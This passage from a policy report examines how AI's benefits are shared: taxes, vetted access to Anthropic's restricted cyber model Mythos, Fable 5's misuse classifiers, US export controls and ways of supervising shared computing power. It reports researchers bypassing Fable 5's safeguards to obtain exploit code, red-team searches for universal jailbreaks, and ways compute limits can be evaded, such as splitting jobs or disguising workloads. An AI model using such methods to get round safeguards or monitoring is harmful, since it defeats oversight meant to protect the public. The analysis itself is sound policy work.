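Other countries could create their own funds. Anthropic cites a proposal by Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy for a British "AI Bond", which would invest in the AI industry and spread the returns across the country. This suits a country with money to invest, but a poor country would have to borrow or cut other spending to buy shares whose prices already reflect high expectations for AI.

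More countries could raise money through taxes than through ownership, because a country without any AI companies can still tax AI services sold within its borders, much as most countries already tax other purchases. The tax scholar David Gamage also proposes dividing multinational companies' taxable profits according to where their customers live. If a country's residents spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax on those sales would raise up to $100 million without giving anyone access to a restricted model. But the country's residents would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. The poorest countries would also raise the least, since their residents buy little AI.

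A national fund also wouldn't give foreigners a say in how much risk they bear. The commissioners in Sanders's bill would use their votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. If a release raised American dividends and put most of its risk on people abroad, the bill would give the commissioners little reason to stop it.

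## Who gets access when a powerful model is too dangerous to release to everyone?

Taxes and public funds can share AI's profits, but a hospital that wants to find weaknesses in its software before an attacker does needs someone to run a capable model on it. A developer that considers its best model dangerous can still let some people use it, or let everyone use some of its capabilities. These arrangements differ in how much the user can do, how much the developer sees, and whether the developer can end the access.

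| Way of giving access | What the user can do | What the developer can see | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Ask questions and hand over tasks, within the safeguards | Requests and answers | Yes |
| Paid programming interface | The same, but automated, in bulk and inside other products | Usually requests and answers, though some business contracts forbid storing them | Yes, which may break the customer's products |
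| Vetted access for named users | Tasks that the safeguards block for everyone else | Who the users are, and usually their requests and answers | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anything their hardware allows, including retraining the model | Nothing | No |

A programming interface is more useful to an attacker than an app that runs the same model, because the attacker can connect the interface to software that probes thousands of systems. Vetted users get abilities that other customers lack and give up some privacy in return.

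A vetted user can also share the results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets a security firm apply to use a restricted model on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A hospital that hires such a firm learns where its weaknesses are but never uses the model, so this form of access spreads little more capability than cash does.

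### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not sell to the public. Anthropic had not built the model for hacking, and its *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to general skill with complex software, since a model that understands a program well enough to repair it can also find ways to break into it. This makes it hard to sell the ability to repair software while withholding the ability to break into it.

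Anthropic announced that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted the software industry to have time to prepare. It had also privately warned senior American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex even though it rated the model as its first with high capability for cybersecurity tasks.

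### Who got in

Anthropic gave a group of organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

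In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos. They are in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a list of countries from the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only country listed that isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

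Anthropic looked for organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose 200 organizations, but most countries have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so their ministries and hospitals would rarely qualify. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

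Those without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi gets the repair with its next update, and nobody has to trust the clinic with the model. But Microsoft won't check a program that the clinic's own staff wrote, or a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

### Whether the restriction made sense

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many security tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence separately for vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means working out how to use a known weakness to break in.

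Mythos Preview did make a real jump in exploit development. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion about the jump arose because an earlier version of Mythos was close to GPT-5.5. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

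The evidence on discovery is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 major organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of computing to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools.

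These findings support the restriction more than its critics acknowledged. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender can often repair a flaw without one. If the biggest advance was in exploits, a general release would have helped attackers more than defenders, and the defenders who had to wait could still search for flaws with older models. But those defenders went without a model that was better at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms overall. Mythos Preview's improvements save the most time for organizations with few security staff, which Glasswing was least likely to admit.

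The restriction was less successful at getting flaws fixed. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

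It is hard to tell how far repairs have caught up since then. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies. The ledger also still covered only a small fraction of the flaws the model had found.

Glasswing achieved more than repairs to open-source software. By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many in their own products, and Anthropic pointed to a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. But large companies can assign engineers to fix flaws, while volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time. Anthropic's initial offer contained 25 times as much credit for using its model as cash for open-source security. Credits help people find more flaws, but maintainers already knew about more flaws than they had time to fix, and cash can pay for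 that time.

### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting access to a model works only until attackers can get a similarly capable one elsewhere, and open-weight models will probably be the easiest source. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for two slightly older open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

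If the six-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between early October and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay six or seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview in May or June 2027. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

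Software makers have to publish repairs early enough for users to install them before attackers can use a comparable model. Suppose that attackers get such a model six months after the restriction begins and need another month to use it well, and that a hospital takes five months to test and install an update on all its machines. The software maker then has to publish the repair within two months of the restriction's start. If it takes four, attackers will have two months to break in.

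Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. In another study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers had published the code but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Writing fixes faster is therefore not enough unless users also get them faster.

A hospital or ministry outside the program can't use the model to check its own systems while the restriction lasts, but a well-funded attacker might steal the model or build something similar. When the restriction ends, everyone gets the ability at once. Immediate release would have given both sides the model earlier, but it would have helped the attacker more. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and can use it the same day, while the hospital has to deal with every such flaw and can't shut down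 its wards to do so.

For slow defenders, a restriction is usually better than immediate release if software makers use the time well. Admitting more defenders would also help, although each new organization is another place from which someone could steal or misuse access. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, in the newsletter Risky Business, argued in June that open models had already made the dispute pointless. It is right that nobody can contain this ability for long, but six months is enough to repair a lot of software.

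### The same model with safeguards

Anthropic kept the ability restricted for only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, then launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this. As late as June 2, the company wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it would need.

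Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for vetted partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. It also required customers to let it store their requests for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many conversations.

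Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across a class of harmful tasks. They found none, though AISI made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

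For most people this was a much better form of sharing than Glasswing. Anyone with a paid account in a country that Anthropic served could use the model for ordinary work. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. But a hospital that wanted to test its own defenses would often get the older model's answer, because the classifiers can't easily tell the hospital from someone attacking it.

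### When a government blocks everyone abroad

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

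The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

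The government let a group of American organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Their complaint is about control as much as access. A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of a dispute it had no part in.

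Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would make shutdowns more predictable for foreign customers but would not give them a say in the decision.

Blocks by nationality or country are a crude safety measure. One nationality block barred a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American criminal. Developers' own blocks go by location, and in early 2025 they kept residents of China, Iran, Russia and several other countries from officially using the leading chatbots. A government hacking unit may be able to get an account through a company abroad, but a medical student in Tehran probably can't. The better argument for these blocks is that they make models harder to copy. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale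 attempts to distill its models in authoritarian countries, and an organization that needs to send millions of requests will find it harder to hide behind false accounts than one that needs to send a few. But a classifier that recognizes distillation would target the copying without excluding the student.

### What safeguards cost legitimate users

Although the classifiers intervene in less than 5% of sessions on average, most of the people affected mean no harm. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious. In a million sessions, a classifier that intervened in 5% and caught all 100 malicious ones would also interrupt 49,900 harmless ones.

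Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. It also preferred releasing the model early with broad safeguards to waiting weeks or months for more precise ones.

Fable 5's restrictions affected biologists much more than the average user, because the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would reroute these requests. Blocking only dangerous biology is difficult because it often involves the same steps as useful biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.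 A similar request today could come from a drug company or from someone trying to make a poison.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these interruptions by about 85%. This mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who could now ask about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. If AI can help medicine as much as Anthropic hopes, these restrictions also harm patients who would otherwise have received a drug sooner.

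Paying customers have some power to reduce interruptions from safety classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. The next version, Fable 5.1, reduced interventions in cybersecurity by roughly 60% for some users. A company can reduce interruptions by building better classifiers, which need not let more attackers through, or by accepting more risk to keep its customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which it has done, at least until an attack happens.

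### Vetting more people

Instead of making the safeguards looser for everyone, a developer can lift them for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | What it permits | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
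| Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Two weeks or more |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | No set time, with the US government involved |

Access has widened greatly since April. An unpaid open-source maintainer can now apply with a passport and a selfie and, if approved, use a stronger model than the one Anthropic first gave to Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 per million input tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had also announced $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

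The remaining requirements are still easier for well-run organizations to meet. Applicants need a paid plan and must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 they must use logins that resist phishing. These precautions are reasonable, since an attacker who broke into a careless clinic could use its access to the model. But the clinics that can't meet them probably have the most security flaws. A security firm that serves many clinics could meet the requirements once for all of them, but someone would have to pay for it.

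Foreign governments may have to share sensitive information with an American company to get access. A central bank that wanted to test its payment system under Specialized Access, for example, would have to describe the work to Anthropic, which reviews applications together with the American government. By default, Anthropic would also store the bank's requests, which might reveal weaknesses the bank had not yet fixed. Anthropic is developing a way for customers to keep this data on infrastructure they control, though automated monitoring would continue.

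Other developers have similar arrangements. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which individuals can also join. In June 2026 it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, although Altman said publicly that he did not consider the process optimal. In 2025 Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, free to selected organizations and researchers. When each company runs its own checks, both defenders and attackers can try another company after one rejects them.

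### The case for open weights

Releasing a model's weights is the strongest form of sharing because recipients don't depend on the provider's goodwill, and it avoids most of the complaints in this debate. According to The Decoder, users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs, save money, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change it or shut it down. The central bank can test its payment system without telling anyone, and the biologist can turn off the refusals. No order from Washington could have switched off a model already running on a European ministry's own computers.

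Open weights give attackers the same freedom as other users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Even if Z.ai trains its next model to refuse, people who downloaded GLM-5.2 will still have it. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

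There is good reason to wait before publishing a model that can do something no open model can. Withholding a harmless model for a month deprives the public of a month's use, but publishing a dangerous one can't be undone. The case for waiting is especially strong in biology, where a software update can't reverse the harm to people.

The argument for withholding a model weakens once an equally capable open model exists, because anyone who can run the open model already has the same abilities. An American or European company could then publish a model at the level of GLM-5.3 without adding much to what attackers can already do with GLM-5.3. Ministries that don't want to depend on one supplier would gain a second choice, though it would still be about half a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. They might also be unable to afford the computing power to run it.

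## Can computing power be shared while its use is controlled?

Governments can withhold computing power more easily than anything else that goes into AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large-scale computing is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver chips, which is impossible with an algorithm once it is published. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only one to three companies at many steps in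 the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that supplier countries control.

These features also make computing power hard to share. A developer that gives away a copy of its model can still use it, but a chip being used by a hospital in Nairobi can't do another job at the same time. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes, so donors give up computing power they could have used or sold. And because there are so few chip manufacturers, a country that one government shuts out has almost nowhere else to get chips.

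### Where the computing power is

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, used public records to identify which of the world's data centers are built for AI. In 2024 the United States had 67% of AI data center capacity, measured by the electricity the centers can draw. If companies carry out their published plans, the United States will have 73% in 2030, and the top ten countries will have 93%. All other countries would have about 3.4 gigawatts between them, less than the 3.8 gigawatts planned for Louisiana.

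Public records probably understate China's share, which is only 5% in the 2030 projection. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States had about three-quarters. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers that were running or under construction in July 2026.

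Africa has just over 140 large commercial data centers of any kind, 64 of them in South Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The United States has 5,427 data centers by Stanford HAI's count. Daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa discourage companies from building there.

Countries with cheap electricity can't easily catch up by selling computing power abroad. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled this trade for 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because chips are the main expense and cost much the same everywhere. Buyers' doubts about a country's laws, contracts or alliances can cancel out this small advantage.

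Even a country with its own data centers may not control them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that, weighted by investment, American companies operated 48% of all projects and 56% of AI projects. Domestic companies operated 19% of the AI projects, and a quarter had no identified operator. The American government can regulate American operators wherever their data centers are.

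### Who lost access to American chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing national security, above all the Chinese military's use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider purpose, to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". Chinese hospitals and universities therefore also lost access. The US government later required licenses for sales to other countries from which chips might reach China, including the United Arab Emirates.

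The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries, including Switzerland, India and Kenya, fell in between. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) through 2027, although small orders did not count and approved cloud companies could install more within separate limits. Sites on the list of the largest data centers average the equivalent of nearly 200,000 H100s each. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some models, with broad exemptions, as the policy researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

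The Biden administration argued that buyers in the middle tier might pass chips to China and that the most powerful AI should be developed in trusted countries. Allowances did not depend on need, so Kenya got the same one as Switzerland. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and no country lost chips because of it.

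Trump preferred to promote exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies offer other countries complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government supports the packages with loans and guarantees. The program's stated aims are to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. It does not take away anyone's access, but it sells the technology rather than giving it away, and the packages must still comply with export controls. A country that accepts a complete package also depends on American suppliers for every part of it.

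The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires sellers to get a license for chips going to any data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The embargoed countries include some very poor ones, such as Somalia and South Sudan. The bureau says these companies could train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Data centers that already serve these customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

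The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of processing performance, in one data center or several linked ones. An H100 chip provides about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At typical efficiency, those chips would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's law on frontier models applies. A company can still use them to adapt an existing model or run a smaller one. Such a threshold lets ordinary users rent chips without permission but stops a frontier developer, unless the developer can rent 760 chips from each of many unconnected data centers.

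The rule also requires buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to get a license for advanced chips, because the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Trade figures support this for Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But American companies in these five countries are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. An Indonesian cloud company therefore needs a license to buy chips that an American competitor in Jakarta can order without one. This may well reduce smuggling, but it also pushes Indonesians toward renting computing power from American companies.

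### What poorer countries may lose

Chip controls on Chinese companies can affect people in other countries who use Chinese models. Developers who can't afford the best closed models often build on open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. AI Singapore, a government program, built a 2025 version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Microsoft has estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek, a Chinese model with a free chatbot, two to four times as much as people in other regions.

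Some of those models may now arrive later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. One source attributed part of that delay to American companies' safeguards against distillation rather than to chip controls.

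A lab's newest model is on average three months old if the lab releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moonshot's users would therefore be about three months further behind on average, if each new model was as good as it would have been otherwise. That is a modest loss for a school and a larger one for a software company whose rivals pay for the latest closed model. The loss would grow if Chinese labs, with less computing power and higher costs, stopped giving away their best work.

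There are good reasons to doubt that the effect will be large. Users keep every model they have already downloaded. Chinese labs have also found ways to do more with fewer chips. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers losing Chinese customers are approaching American clients, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in under a month, to $7.19 an hour. If the fall lasts, it would help developers in poor countries.

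The delay also improves safety by giving hospitals more time to fix their software before attackers can download the next model. Whether that outweighs the harm to a start-up in Nairobi depends on how dangerous the next model would have been. The November rule doesn't account for that danger, because it limits computing power by where a company is based, not by what it is building.

### Ways to supervise shared computing power

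A donor that wants to control how recipients use its computing power can keep the chips and let recipients use them remotely. Most frontier developers also use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI, so this is not an inferior form of access. Renting also lets a donor give an exact amount of computing power. At $7.19 per chip per hour, and assuming typical efficiency, a training run of 10^25 operations on B300 chips would cost roughly $20 million. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. A middle-income country or an aid agency could pay for a run of this size.

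In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 methods of supervising AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. The table shows the methods that matter most for sharing computing power.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | The provider limits or suspends a customer's account | Works today | The customer can go to another provider |
| Workload classification | Software infers from power use, network traffic and chip activity whether a job is AI training | Works today with cooperative customers | Customers might disguise their jobs |
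| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the data center | Works today | Visits take a lot of labor and can't be continuous |
| Customer identity checks | The provider verifies who owns the customer and why it wants the chips | Near-term | Customers can split their orders among providers |
| Location checks by software | Trusted servers time how quickly a chip replies | Near-term | They show where a chip is, not what it does |
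| Metering on the chip | The chip counts its operations and can stop at a set limit | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switch on the chip | The chip stops unless someone renews its license | Needs research | Importing countries would object |

The methods that work today mostly depend on the provider keeping the chips in its own building. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Classifiers can add to these records by recognizing AI training, which they did with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in tests that Ansari cites. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to hide what they are doing.

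Classifiers also reveal little about what a computation is for. A model that identifies crop diseases and one that designs toxins could use the same chips for the same number of hours. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the customer's data or code, which a foreign government may not allow. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, might eventually solve this. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips work on one chip at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

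Dividing the work makes any limit on computing power easier to evade. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would notice only if they shared information about their customers. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this can work for frontier models.

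A limit on shared computing power that is high enough to be useful will not stop every dangerous project. Retraining a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to create it, so someone with a modest grant of computing time could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. For small grants, checking who the recipient is matters more than counting operations.

Supervising chips is harder once the recipient owns them. Location checks are the most promising near-term method, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world could run these checks for under $1 million over several years. The checks would help catch smuggling, the stated reason for restricting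 the five countries in the November rule, and might let Indonesian companies buy chips on the same terms as American ones.

Chips that meter their own use or switch themselves off are much further away. By one estimate, they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. If chipmakers started now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Nobody can add these features to the millions of chips already installed, and a government with a good laboratory could probably defeat them on a few chips. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

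### Pooling computing power

Countries that can't afford a large data center alone could buy one together. European countries already share supercomputers. The European Union's supercomputing body allocates half the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and the countries that helped pay for it divide the rest in proportion to their contributions. This works well for members that can pay, but a pool that included poor countries would need richer members or donors to cover some of the poor countries' share.

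Proposals for wider pools of computing power have different purposes. At their November 2025 meeting in Johannesburg, G20 leaders backed an AI for Africa Initiative that aims partly to widen access to computing power. It relies on voluntary contributions, and the United States, which has most of the computing power, boycotted the meeting. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want democracies to build up AI infrastructure while they have a chance to pull ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites, and offers access to advanced chips as a reason to join. The last two proposals would share computing power among allies, probably leaving out most poor countries.

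The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a more modest goal that suits countries with less money. It argues that a country outside the United States and China can't control every layer of AI, but that a minimum of pooled computing power would make its dependence reversible. The pool would need to keep the tax office and the hospitals running on an older open-weight model while the government looked for another supplier, but it would not need to train frontier models.

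### Would the recipient be independent?

People who use shared computing power can keep the models they train and the skills they gain, even if their use is closely supervised. If a university in Accra trains a model for Ghanaian languages on a rented cluster and keeps the weights, the provider can end the rental but can't take back the model. The university can run it elsewhere, and its engineers know how to build another. The university would keep much less from a subscription to a finished model.

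But the university can't count on getting more computing power. If the provider is an American company, the American government can order it to stop, as it did in June when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Using several suppliers reduces this risk. Brookings (2026) calls the general approach "managed interdependence" and recommends that countries diversify their suppliers and make sure they can move work between them. Malaysia hosts data centers of both Amazon and Alibaba for this reason. But Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that infrastructure in Malaysia may now be subject to both American and Chinese law.

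A regional pool that owned its chips would be better protected. If the United States changed its policy, the pool could not buy new chips, but the old ones would keep working for years, long enough to negotiate or find a replacement. An off-switch would remove this protection. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote shutdown because it would give chip-producing states, at present mainly the United States, so much power over them. Some engineers suggest requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve each license, but nobody has worked out the details.

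The type of supervision matters more to a recipient's independence than the amount. Outsiders can use inspections, usage reports and location checks to monitor shared computing power, but not to shut it down. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent but can't turn them off. A regional pool could accept such supervision today and still have a fallback that no foreign government controls.

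The donor would bear more risk under this arrangement. If inspectors found a member using the pool to develop a cyberweapon, the donor could only refuse to send more chips, because the existing ones would already be in the region. With a rented cluster, it could end the project the same day. Donors that worry about misuse will therefore prefer to rent out computing power, and will be most willing to hand over chips when the pool is too small to train a dangerous model. A pool of 760 H100s would be too small to train a frontier model. It could serve as a small fallback, but it would not let the region compete with the companies it now depends on.

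## What have treaties on genetic resources and the deep seabed delivered?

A country that wants chips, models or money from AI developers has to offer something in return or rely on a rule that obliges developers to share. Governments have written such rules before, in treaties on biological diversity and the law of the sea. In both cases, companies from a few rich countries had most of the technology. Developing countries had plants and microbes that some of those companies wanted, but they had little to bargain with over the deep seabed except their votes.

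### The bargain over genetic resources

Until the 1990s, a drug company could usually collect a plant or a soil microbe abroad, develop a medicine from it and owe the country of origin nothing. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognizes each state's rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Anyone who wants to use them needs the state's advance consent and a contract on "mutually agreed terms" for sharing the results. The user can share money, such as royalties, or other benefits, such as training and joint research.

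The convention gave states little help once a sample had left the country. The Nagoya Protocol, which governments added in 2010, therefore requires each member to check that people who use genetic resources in its territory obtained them legally in the country of origin. Germany, for example, must check on German companies that work with Kenyan microbes. The United States has joined neither treaty, although it has many of the largest drug companies and most of the leading AI developers.

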